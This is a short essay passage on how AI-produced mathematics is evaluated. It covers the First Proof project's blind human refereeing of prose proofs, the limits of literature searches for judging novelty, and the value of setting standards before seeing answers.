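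The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, gave AI systems problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. It accepted proofs in ordinary prose, so people had to judge them instead of a proof checker such as Lean. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who wrote them. They could judge novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions when a good argument had a flaw, whereas Lean would reject the proof. But their verdicts were subjective, and the organisers would need to repeat the reviewing for each new system.

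Literature searches transfer more easily to other fields, provided that somebody can say exactly what is supposed to be new. A theorem is a precise claim, so a searcher knows when they have found it. A research proposal can present an old method under new names, and a story has no single claim to look up. Searching for a story's phrases finds copied wording but not a borrowed plot. A publisher would learn more by asking an experienced reader to name the closest earlier story and explain the difference, as Sothanaphan does with Pomerance's paper, than by asking for a novelty score out of five.

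Evaluators in any field could also follow Bloom and decide what matters before they see the answers, as an advertising agency does when it writes a brief. He chose problems whose solutions would deserve publication in a good journal if a person had found them, and he calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Judges who commit in advance can't lower the standard for a machine they admire, or raise it once a machine has met it. But the machine can then only answer questions that somebody has already thought to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find good problems, a skill for which Erdős was as famous as for his theorems.
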